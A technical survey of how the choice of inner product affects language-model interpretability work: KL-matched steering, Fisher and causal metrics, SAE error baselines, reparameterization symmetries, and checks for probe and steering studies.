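In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested the approximation in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi computed F before each intervention, added a small vector a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the model, and measured the resulting KL. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

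### A ranking that reverses

Suppose F is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100, and a behavior score has gradient g = (1, 4), so a small step v changes the score by g·v. A researcher wants to know which coordinate influences the behavior more.

| Step | Euclidean length | Change in behavior score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

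At equal length, a step along the second coordinate looks four times as strong as one along the first, but it disturbs the model's predictions a hundred times as much. When both steps have a KL of 0.005, the first changes the score by 0.1 and the second by 0.04.

Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 turns F into the identity and g into (1, 0.4). In those units, steps of length 0.1 along the first and second coordinates change the score by 0.1 and 0.04, so the ranking at equal length now agrees with the ranking at equal KL. The change of units reversed the ranking at equal length but left the ranking at equal KL unchanged.

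In general, if a direction v is scaled to a KL of κ, the score changes by about

√(2κ) × g·v / √(v·(Fv)).

The direction that maximizes this is F^(-1)g, the shortest-step formula with M = F. In this example, it is (1, 0.04), almost parallel to the first axis, whereas the best direction at a fixed length is g, which is (1, 4).

Some steering methods already set strength this way. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) scales its vectors using a limit on KL. Entesari and colleagues optimize a separate steering vector for each position in a response and penalize ½v·(Fv) instead of the vector's squared length.

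### Comparing a steering vector with random ones

Researchers often test whether a steering vector is specific to its concept by checking that it beats random vectors. If the random vectors match it only in length, they may disturb the model much less, so beating them is weak evidence of specificity. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore match vectors by KL divergence in *STEERCHECK*.

The main audit used a vector against sycophancy for Qwen3-14B, built by averaging the differences between activations on contrasting pairs of examples. A search then found the coefficient that gave an average KL between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, measured over 16 tokens. Changing a fifty-fifty prediction to 71–29 is a KL of about 0.1. The coefficient for each control vector came from the same search, which did not use the behavior scores.

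Each of three families contained 320 controls. The first is isotropic, meaning its controls point in uniformly random directions. The second points in random directions within the span of the activations' top eight principal components. The third repeats the construction of the real vector but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which is meant to remove the concept and keep everything else.

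The behavior score was a difference between the model's scores for two answers, averaged over 128 questions. The real vector raised it by 4.23.

| Control family | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Top eight components | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Flipped signs | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

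Luo and colleagues required in advance that the real vector beat all three families of controls at a corrected significance level of 0.01, on both the mean effect and the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects. It failed the first requirement against the sign-flipped controls (p = 0.016). It failed the second against every family, because steering moved at least seven questions by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. They say they don't know how often the second requirement would reject a vector that works.

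The sign-flipped controls are hard to beat because many of them are similar to the real vector. If every pair had the same difference d, flipping signs would always give a multiple of d. In the audit, a quarter of the sign-flipped controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Using more pairs doesn't fix this, because the spread of the cosines depends mainly on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average. Luo and colleagues found a spread of at least 0.44 in all 21 combinations of model, behavior and layer they checked.

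Across all 960 controls, the effect rose quickly with the cosine and then leveled off. Controls with a cosine near 0.3 had 73 percent of the real vector's effect, and those near 0.5 had 85 percent. Beating isotropic controls therefore shows that direction matters, but it doesn't show that the effect is specific to the real vector's direction.

The isotropic controls also raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. The small-step formula can't explain this because it predicts opposite effects for v and −v, which would make random directions average to zero. At this KL, disturbing the model in almost any direction apparently makes it somewhat less sycophantic on this test.

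After matching by KL, the audit still depends on coordinates, because its cosines are Euclidean and "every direction equally likely" is defined only once lengths and angles are fixed. In the ranking example, suppose a researcher draws isotropic directions and scales each to the same KL. On average, 91 percent of that KL comes from the second coordinate. If a second researcher multiplies that coordinate by 10 before doing the same, the average is 50 percent. The two researchers would be comparing their vector with different sets of random controls, even though every control has the same KL.

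Luo and colleagues also checked that a vector could meet all the requirements. A vector for continuing English text in French did so in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a vector for reducing toxicity did so only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. None of these three results was robust to a slight departure from the assumption that the two members of a pair are interchangeable.

Their other audits tested whether an effect carries over to new data. They built new vectors from factual claims and tested them on 1,024 further claims in three models. The effect on the score carried over only in Qwen3-14B, and accuracy did not improve significantly in any of the models. They also tested the vectors on 64 facts, each presented once with a user who got it wrong and once with a user who got it right. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering helped the model correct the mistaken user.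 In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model more likely to disagree with users rather than more accurate.

### The cost of steering with the wrong metric

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, calculated how much extra disturbance the wrong inner product causes. For a given rise in the score of a probe with weights w, the shortest-step formula gives a multiple of F^(-1)w if length is measured with F, and of M^(-1)w if it is measured with another matrix M. The ratio of the second step's KL to the first's is

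R = (w·(M^(-1)FM^(-1)w)) × (w·(F^(-1)w)) / (w·(M^(-1)w))².

R is never less than 1, and it equals 1 only when the two steps are parallel.

In the two-number example, the probe has weights (1, 10). Suppose the output metric happens to be Σ^(-1), which has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, and the researcher uses Euclidean length, so M is the identity. The three products are 1 + 100 × 100 = 10,001, 1 + 1 = 2, and 1 + 100 = 101. Hence

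R = 10,001 × 2 / 101² = 1.96,

so the Euclidean step causes almost twice the disturbance for the same rise in the score. After the second coordinate is multiplied by 10, Euclidean length agrees with the output metric and R is 1.

The penalty depends on the probe as well as the metric. For the same F, a probe that reads only one coordinate has R = 1, because both steps lie along that coordinate. The gradient (1, 4) from the ranking example has R = 6.4. Wang and colleagues show that R is 1 plus the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean of the factor by which M is wrong, taken over the directions that the probe uses. If M is wrong by the same factor in every direction, R is therefore 1 and there is no penalty. If the largest factor is k times the smallest, R can't exceed (1 + k)²/(4k), which is 25.5 in the example.

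Wang and colleagues computed F exactly in GPT-2 Small and found it far from Euclidean. At every layer they measured, the closest multiple of the identity differed from F by more than 97 percent of F's size. F's largest eigenvalue was at least about 50 million times its smallest, so the upper limit on R was in the millions.

They then steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B to change verb forms, such as from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Each method had to bring the probability of the new form, relative to the old one, to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They compared each of the other methods with FishBack by the KL over all other tokens, using only cases where both methods reached the target. The table gives the median ratio of the other method's KL to FishBack's, so values above 1 favor FishBack.

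| Model and layers | FishBack with F replaced by the identity | Contrastive Activation Addition | Best existing method in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layers 3 to 11 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 1.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 | 2.45 | 1.77 | 1.49 |

The first column isolates the effect of the metric, and the gains there are real but far below the theoretical limit. At the deepest layer tested in each of the two larger models, the advantage mostly disappeared, with only 1 of 18 comparisons significant in Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 in Qwen3-8B.

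These experiments don't test the formula exactly, because F is too close to singular to invert reliably. Wang and colleagues first add a multiple of the identity to F. They also fix how much of each step lies along the probe's own weights, at 0.3 of its length in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models, and take only the remainder from F. Both choices use the Euclidean inner product. They prove that the first keeps its meaning under uniform rescaling, but it doesn't when coordinates are rescaled unequally. Picozzi found numerically that converting the added matrix along with everything else gave the same step in every coordinate system, while resetting it to the identity each time gave a substantially different one.

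The comparison also leaves out cases where a method failed to reach the target. In Qwen3-8B, the version with the identity reached 23 to 36 percent of its targets, while FishBack reached 68 to 75 percent. The 2.45 ratio therefore covers a minority of cases.

### Why sparse autoencoder errors once looked unusually harmful

The outcome of a 2024 dispute about GPT-2 depended on the choice of random baseline. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from its learned features, but never exactly. Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with these reconstructions and found that the model's predictions changed much more than when he added random vectors with the same Euclidean length as the reconstruction errors. The errors seemed to point in unusually harmful directions, and Gurnee called them pathological.

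Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on about 2 million tokens with a different baseline. Gurnee's random vectors were isotropic, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim sampled artificial activations from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real ones, subtracted one from another, and scaled the difference to the length of the autoencoder's error. They also tried differences between two real activations.

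Both baselines changed the predictions more than isotropic vectors did, and their average KL was generally close to that of the reconstructions. The match was nearly exact at layer 6, but the gap varied considerably between layers. Much of the reconstructions' apparent harm therefore came from comparing them with isotropic vectors, whose length lies mostly in directions that barely affect the model.

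The baseline also has to avoid subtracting part of the original activation, which earlier work did by moving each activation toward a randomly chosen one. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction by itself causes a larger change in the output. It also accounted for most of the difference that earlier work had seen between real and artificial targets.

The result also bears on the worked example's assumption that the output metric is Σ^(-1). Under that assumption, covariance-matched vectors would disturb the output less than isotropic vectors of the same length, for any covariance matrix and at least for small steps. In the two-number example, v·(Fv) would average 10 over covariance-matched unit vectors and 50.5 over isotropic ones. GPT-2 Small showed the opposite pattern, so its output is more sensitive to high-variance directions than Σ^(-1) implies.

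*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of its length. The errors are therefore systematic, even if they are no more harmful than suitable random vectors. This would be consistent with autoencoders regularly missing some of what the activation encodes.

### What matching by KL depends on

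Matching interventions by KL removes the dependence on coordinates, but the result depends on the text used to measure KL. Suppose a steering vector affects the model's output only on code, and the neutral prompts contain no code. The measured KL stays near zero, so the search settles on a very large coefficient, which could severely disrupt the model when it writes code. Average KL also hides how the disturbance is spread across prompts. A KL of 0.1 on every prompt has the same average as a KL of 10 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest.

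A KL of 0.1 over 16 tokens doesn't describe the same intervention as a KL of 0.1 over 500, because steering changes the text that the model later takes as input. Entesari and colleagues show that the KL of a whole response is the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over text written by the steered model. Their penalty uses text from the unsteered model instead, which is easier to compute. They prove that its gradient is accurate to first order in the size of the steering vectors for a response of fixed length, but the error bound grows with the vectors and with the number of steered tokens. Across four models and two tasks, their method still found the highest average reward in six of seven settings.

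The quadratic formula also fails for large steps. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, starting at even odds, and steering adds a number to the log-odds of the first token. F is then 0.25.

| Change in log-odds | New probability | ½c² v·(Fv) | KL from old to new | KL from new to old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 2.65 | 1.62 | 0.64 |

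KL divergence isn't symmetric, and its two directions agree only for small steps. Luo and colleagues measure the KL from the unsteered to the steered predictions, while Entesari and colleagues limit the KL in the other direction. The same numerical limit can permit very different changes depending on the direction used.

The predicted best direction may stay accurate at longer steps than the predicted KL does. In small artificial models where Wang and colleagues could compute the exact answer, their steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the length at which the quadratic formula is guaranteed to be accurate. The direction F^(-1)w still had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the exact KL-minimizing direction.

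Real transformers can behave less smoothly. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved activations at an early layer of GPT-2 Small in 100 small steps and measured how far the final layer's activation shifted. It typically changed little at first and then jumped. When they moved toward another real activation, the shift rose most steeply at a distance of about 21, more than a third of a typical activation's length of 56. When they moved toward a random point with matching mean and covariance, the distance was about 26. A Fisher matrix computed at the starting point describes the flat region and can greatly underestimate the effect of a step that leaves it.

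If the quadratic formula were exact, the ranking of directions at equal length would be the same at every length, because c² multiplies each KL equally. Lee and Heimersheim found a case where the ranking changed with length. For autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions, the effect of sparsity on how much the errors disturbed the output reversed between short and long steps.

Luo and colleagues measure the KL directly for each vector, which avoids errors in predicting it. But a comparison made at one strength may not hold at others, because the behavioral effect in their tests didn't grow in proportion to √κ. The vector with the stronger effect at a KL of 0.1 could have the weaker effect at a KL of 1.

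## Is there a right inner product for a language model?

At the final layer of a language model, training doesn't determine a single inner product that researchers could use for every penalty, angle and step size. Inside the network, the architecture does favor Euclidean length, but that doesn't make Euclidean length a good measure of what an activation encodes or what an edit does.

### What the softmax leaves open

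A language model stores an output vector γ(y) for each token y. The token's score is the dot product h·γ(y) with the final activation h, so each output vector is a probe for its own token. The softmax makes the token's probability proportional to e^(h·γ(y)).

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out how much freedom this leaves. Replace every h with Ah, where A is invertible, and every γ(y) with A^(-T)γ(y) + β, where β is any fixed vector. The new score is

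(Ah)·(A^(-T)γ(y) + β) = h·γ(y) + (Ah)·β.

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The training loss depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, so both versions have the same training loss.

The angle between two output vectors can differ greatly between versions of a model that make identical predictions. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every output vector by 10, the predictions don't change, but the vectors become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98.

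Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) proved a converse in *All or None*. Suppose two models have activations of the same dimension and always predict the same probabilities. If one model's activations span the whole space, and so do the differences between its output vectors, then an invertible matrix relates the two models in this way. Otherwise, the models have to match only on the subspace that affects the predictions, and can differ arbitrarily elsewhere.

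Under suitable conditions, if one such model has a linear probe that predicts, from a text's activation, how the model would answer a question appended to that text, then they all do. The angles between directions, however, are not guaranteed to be the same across these models.

### An inner product based on concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed choosing an inner product on semantic grounds. They define a concept as a feature of the output that can change while everything else stays the same, such as whether a word is male or female. The male-to-female direction is the one shared by differences like γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man).

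Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular.

To find one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, with every word equally likely, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. If a causal inner product exists and enough mutually separable concepts span the space, then

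γ·(Cov(γ)^(-1)γ')

is a causal inner product, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary.

Output vectors are probe weights, so the matching metric for steering vectors is the inverse of the metric for output vectors, which gives M = Cov(γ). The shortest-step formula then turns a concept's output direction w into the steering vector Cov(γ)^(-1)w, the one they use. When the coordinates change, Cov(γ) changes with the output vectors, so this edit is the same in every coordinate system.

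It isn't the only causal inner product, though. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, and making d concepts perpendicular to one another fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them. The remaining d (4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B) are the lengths of the concept directions.

For example, suppose two separable concepts have output directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). These directions are perpendicular under the inner product whose matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and also under the one whose matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 101). Both have length 1 under the first inner product. Under the second, (1, 0) still has length 1 but (1, 1) has length 10. The cosine between (1, 0) and (0, 1) also changes, from −0.71 to −0.10.

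Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for choosing among these options. Using Cov(γ)^(-1) gives every concept the same variance across the vocabulary. It also makes the metric depend on the tokenizer, because the covariance weights a rare fragment of code as much as a common word.

### Evidence from LLaMA-2, and an objection

They tested this inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, with 4 to 63 word pairs per concept. Most were verb forms and other word relations, such as singular to plural, and four were changes of language.

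For 26 concepts, the difference between the two words of a pair aligned much better with the average difference for the other pairs than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Most pairs of concepts were close to perpendicular, apart from related ones such as two verb forms. Adding the male-to-female steering vector to the final activation for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen" and barely changed the odds of "King" against "king".

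Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that whitening makes almost everything perpendicular. They mainly criticized a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025), which applied the approach to hierarchies such as mammals within animals. They reran its experiments with invented categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same near-perpendicular pattern. They also found it when they replaced the trained output vectors with random ones, and when they tested words for joy and sadness, which they expected to point in opposite directions.

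A short calculation supports them. Whitening n output vectors in d dimensions makes their covariance the identity, which limits the root-mean-square inner product between two different tokens to √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) of the vectors' average squared length. For LLaMA-2, with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, that limit is 1.5 percent, whatever the model has learned.

Even the exceptions may result from how the researchers built the concepts. If three token vectors a, b and c are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between a − c and b − c is 0.5. Two verb-form concepts that start from the same verbs would therefore look related even in an untrained model. Similarly, English-to-French looked related to French-to-German and French-to-Spanish but not to German-to-Spanish, which shares no language with it.

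The steering experiment isn't independent evidence either. Adding αv to the final activation changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" by exactly αv·(γ(King) − γ(king)), so the experiment measures the same near-zero inner product.

The objection does not apply to the agreement between word pairs within a concept, because whitening random vectors would not make "king" and "queen" differ in the same way as "man" and "woman". This agreement is evidence that the pairs share a direction, but it does not favor one inner product over another.

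Even under a transformation that makes opposites such as joy and sadness look perpendicular, a researcher can steer in both directions by adding or subtracting the difference between their vectors. Golechha and colleagues overstate one point when they write that such a transformation makes this impossible.

Park, Choe and Veitch also compared their causal inner product with the Euclidean one. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were close to perpendicular under both. In Google's Gemma-2B, this pattern appeared only under the causal inner product. Whitening could produce the same difference in any model whose output vectors vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. The Gemma result therefore shows that Euclidean angles can mislead at the final layer, but not that the causal angles are correct.

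The theory also covers only the last layer, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out, but researchers usually steer and probe earlier layers.

### The case for Euclidean length

Normalization layers limit which changes of coordinates are possible inside a transformer. RMSNorm divides each activation by a multiple of its Euclidean length before applying its learned factors.

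Suppose we multiply the second of two coordinates by 10. RMSNorm then divides the activation (3, 4) by a number 8.0 times as large as before, but divides (4, 0.3) by a number only 1.25 times as large. The next layer's weights could undo the factor of 10, but no fixed matrix can undo a shrinkage that differs from one input to the next. A general linear map of the residual stream therefore changes what the model computes, rather than just relabeling the coordinates.

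Rotating an activation doesn't change the norm that normalization divides it by. So, as *ARO* (2026) explains, if we rotate every matrix that writes to the residual stream and apply the reverse rotation in every matrix that reads from it, the model computes the same function. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) adds that rescaling the residual stream by the same constant at every layer also leaves the function unchanged. Both results require multiplying the normalization's learned factors into the weights that read the normalized activation, which doesn't change the function.

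If the learned factors stay in the normalization layers, fewer coordinate changes preserve the model's function. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs do, as long as the factors distinguish every coordinate from the others.

Rotations and uniform rescaling preserve Euclidean angles, and the only inner products that all rotations leave unchanged are multiples of the Euclidean one. So if a researcher wants a fixed matrix M for the residual stream that depends on neither the data nor the choice of orthonormal axes, the only candidate, up to scale, is the identity. This is a better reason than habit to use the Euclidean inner product. It also supports ridge penalties on raw activations over penalties on standardized ones, because standardizing depends on the axes in which the activations are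 stored.

However, the argument doesn't rule out metrics that change with the coordinates, such as one based on covariance. It also doesn't show that vectors of equal Euclidean length have equal effects. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average entry of the activation from every entry. Adding the same number to every coordinate therefore has no effect on any later layer, however long the added vector is.

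The argument also depends on where we read the activation. Just after normalization, we could double the learned scale factor for one coordinate and halve the weights that multiply that coordinate in every matrix that reads it. The model's function would stay the same, but Euclidean angles at that point would change.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites a model to have a wider residual stream while computing the same function, so even the number of coordinates is partly arbitrary. The angles between activations are the same in both versions, but the typical cosine between random vectors, about 1/√d for width d, is smaller in the wider one.

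### Does gradient descent favor Euclidean geometry?

The loss does not determine the final layer's inner product, but the training algorithm may. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) suggested in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that this explains why Euclidean angles had worked fairly well in LLaMA-2.

Their core argument is about a difference f between two contexts and a difference g between two output vectors, which training pushes toward a large dot product. The gradient of f·g is g with respect to f and f with respect to g. Gradient descent therefore moves each vector in the direction of the other, so f + g grows while f − g shrinks. If f starts at (1, 0) and g at (0, 1), the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.96 once f + g has grown by a factor of 2.7.

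They proved that, for a simplified part of next-token prediction, gradient descent aligns a concept's context and output directions in this way if the two directions start out perpendicular and equally long. A further result then implies that the output directions of unrelated concepts are perpendicular in the ordinary Euclidean sense.

In simulations with three to seven binary concepts, the cosine between matching context and output directions averaged 0.97 to 0.99. In LLaMA-2-7B, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with related word concepts than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

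The near-perpendicular concepts they also found in LLaMA-2 are weak evidence, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. The alignment between sentences and words is more informative. But f in a real model is the output of a deep network rather than a vector that training can move freely. The Gemma-2B result also shows that training doesn't always make Euclidean angles at the final layer meaningful.

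### Queries and keys

Euclidean angles have no special status in attention. An attention head computes a query q = W_Q h at one position and a key k = W_K h' at another, and the attention score depends on q·k. Replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ^(-T)W_K leaves every score unchanged for any invertible matrix Λ. Yao and colleagues show that no fixed inner product on keys is unchanged by all these replacements. Even uniform rescaling rules one out, since doubling every key and halving every query preserves the scores but quadruples the inner product between any two keys.

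Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. In these models, Λ can generally only rotate and rescale each pair separately, but rescaling can still change cosines. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) have cosine 0. Multiplying their second pair of coordinates by 3 changes the cosine to −0.8, while dividing by 3 changes it to 0.8. In both cases, attention stays the same if the second pair of coordinates in the queries is rescaled by the inverse factor.

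This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys that have a high cosine similarity to others. Two versions of the same model could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest a replacement that doesn't have this problem. If Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries the model actually computes, the squared distance

(k₁ − k₂)·(Ω(k₁ − k₂))

is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice. Their point is that the cosines can't explain why.

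*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) likewise locates the exact continuous symmetries of transformers in linear parts such as attention heads. A head's output can undergo any invertible linear change before the model maps it back to the residual stream, since the output matrix can undo the change. A steering vector of length one added there can therefore have almost any effect, depending on the coordinates the head uses for its output.

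### Metrics from data and from the output

Covariance and output-based metrics change with the coordinates, so they avoid these problems, but each depends on something else.

A metric based on activation covariance depends on the texts and token positions in the sample. For example, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* computes a whitened cosine using a covariance estimated from 600 prompts, which is zero in all but at most 599 directions. The paper adds 0.001 to the diagonal, which gives each zero-variance direction a weight of 1,000 in the inverse. It reports that the largest eigenvalue of the adjusted covariance is less than 400,000 times the smallest, so the most variable direction could have a weight as low as 0.0025. If two steering vectors have even a small component in the directions the prompts don't cover, their whitened cosine depends mostly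 on that component and on the choice of 0.001.

Whitening also gives every direction equal importance, whether or not it carries much information. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) found that the leading directions in image encoders held 66 to 69 percent of the average squared length before whitening. After whitening, the top k of d directions hold exactly k/d, which is 95/768, or 12 percent, in the encoder CLIP ViT-L/14.

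An output-based metric depends on the context. At the final layer it is H, the probability-weighted covariance of the output vectors. Suppose four tokens have the output vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the model splits its probability evenly between the first two, H is diag(1, 0), and a step along the second coordinate has length zero. If it splits its probability between the other two, a step along the first coordinate has length zero.

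If all four tokens are equally likely, H has 0.5 twice on the diagonal and equals Cov(γ). The causal inner product is therefore the output-based metric for a model that assigns every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Real predictions are far more concentrated, so Cov(γ) is a poor guide to how much a particular step changes them. Park and colleagues make a related criticism of the earlier work in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. A causal steering vector may leave the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged, but the probabilities of both can still fall as other tokens become more likely.

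Their method, dual steering, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction H^(-1)w, recomputing H each time. They prove that, among activations with a given probe score, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original lies on this path. If the concept's probability also separates cleanly from everything else, the same activation changes the other content least.

One experiment steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs to third-person forms after a phrase ending "to build and". Adding the probe's weights shifted probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering shifted it from "maintain" to "maintains". Adding a vector directly did better when the vector was a difference between average activations, which is already a steering vector and doesn't need converting.

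The method still relies on Euclidean length when the model is confident. If the model predicts only "father" and "uncle", H contains no variation from "father" to "mother", and no step can satisfy Hv = w for a male-to-female probe. Park and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the identity to H. For a probe that lies entirely in directions where H is zero, the step is then the probe's weights, as in ordinary steering. They tested only models' final softmax layers and left intermediate layers to future work.

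| Metric M for steering vectors | What it depends on | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (Euclidean) | the stored coordinates, apart from rotations and overall scale | inside attention heads and just after normalization |
| Inverse activation covariance | the texts and token positions in the sample | with fewer activations than coordinates |
| Covariance of output vectors | the vocabulary, and the choice to give each concept equal variance | before the final layer, and when predictions are concentrated |
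| Sensitivity of the output (H or F) | the current context, and the output it measures | for large steps, and when the model is confident |

The choice of inner product should depend on the claim being made. For predicting whether one probe's ranking will carry over to another dataset, that dataset's covariance is the natural choice, as the results on covariance-weighted cosines showed. For comparing the side effects of two edits, the output-based metric fits better, and measuring the KL divergence directly is better still. Fitting a probe to a few hundred examples requires a prior over thousands of directions. For the residual stream, the Euclidean inner product is a reasonable default for that prior, and validation on new data can support or undermine it.

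### Does one trained model have one geometry?

A researcher might object that people study the one model that training produced, not every model that computes the same function, and that the angles between directions in that model are facts about it.

Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that it narrows what such angles can show. If an angle differs between two sets of weights that compute the same function, it is a property of one set of weights and the training that produced it. A more general claim requires showing that the angle is stable across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do.

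*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows that changing the coordinates of an image classifier's activations can change their cosines and nearest neighbors, even though the network computes the same function. The changes were larger when the new coordinates stretched the activations more unevenly.

Training fixes the numbers in a model's activations, but it doesn't determine whether a unit of one coordinate should count as much as a unit of another. Computing an ordinary cosine from those numbers means choosing the identity matrix as the inner product. A given edit changes a probe's score and the next-token probabilities by the same amount whichever inner product we choose.

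Deployment can also change a model's coordinates. SliceGPT and QuaRot, two compression methods, rotate the residual stream as part of the process. A rotation alone wouldn't change the predictions of a ridge probe refitted on raw activations, but it could change those of a probe fitted on standardized activations or trained with Adam.

The objection still largely holds for a company monitoring one model. If a probe works on that model's traffic, it doesn't matter whether another training run would have put the probe at a different angle. Problems arise when someone uses the angle or the step size to explain what the model represents.

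### What a study should report

Yao and colleagues propose that a study of representations state what kind of object it studies, how it produced that object, what it claims about it, and where in the model it read the activations. The study should also check the analysis as a whole, not only each step. For instance, a difference in means transforms correctly under any invertible matrix, but a conclusion based on its cosine with another vector holds only under rotations and uniform rescaling, and a conclusion that depends on fixing its length holds only under rotations and reflections.

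Any claim can meet the invariance standard if the researcher allows few enough changes of coordinates, so it is more informative to report how many changes the claim remains true under. Inside attention heads, the architecture sets a minimum set of changes that a claim must hold under, and a claim that holds only under rotations doesn't meet it.

For probes, this means reporting any rescaling of the activations, the penalty strength and how the software scales it, the optimizer, and when training stopped. For steering vectors, it means reporting the vector's length before and after normalization, the average activation length at the steered layer, and the measured effect on the model's predictions. Papers often leave out these details.

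A few further checks can show whether a result depends on the metric. Most of them reuse stored activations and cost little.

| Check | What a changed result would reveal |
|---|---|
| Multiply all activations by 10 and refit with the same settings | dependence on overall scale |
| Refit on raw, standardized and whitened activations, tuning the penalty each time | dependence on the metric in the penalty |
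| Rotate the activations at random before standardizing them or training with Adam | dependence on the stored axes |
| Rank steering vectors at equal length and at equal KL, at several strengths | dependence on the step-size convention |
| Repeat an angle measurement with random word lists or untrained vectors | a pattern that high dimension or whitening produces by itself |
| Repeat the analysis on a model trained from another seed | dependence on one training run |

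The covariance for whitening should come from a large sample of unlabeled text. After each refit, the researcher should convert the weights back to the original coordinates and compare the probes by their scores on new examples, because comparing their weights by cosine would reintroduce the Euclidean inner product.

A probe always varies somewhat between refits, and a researcher can measure how much by refitting it on resampled examples in the same coordinates. If changing the metric changes the scores no more than resampling does, the result doesn't depend on the metric.
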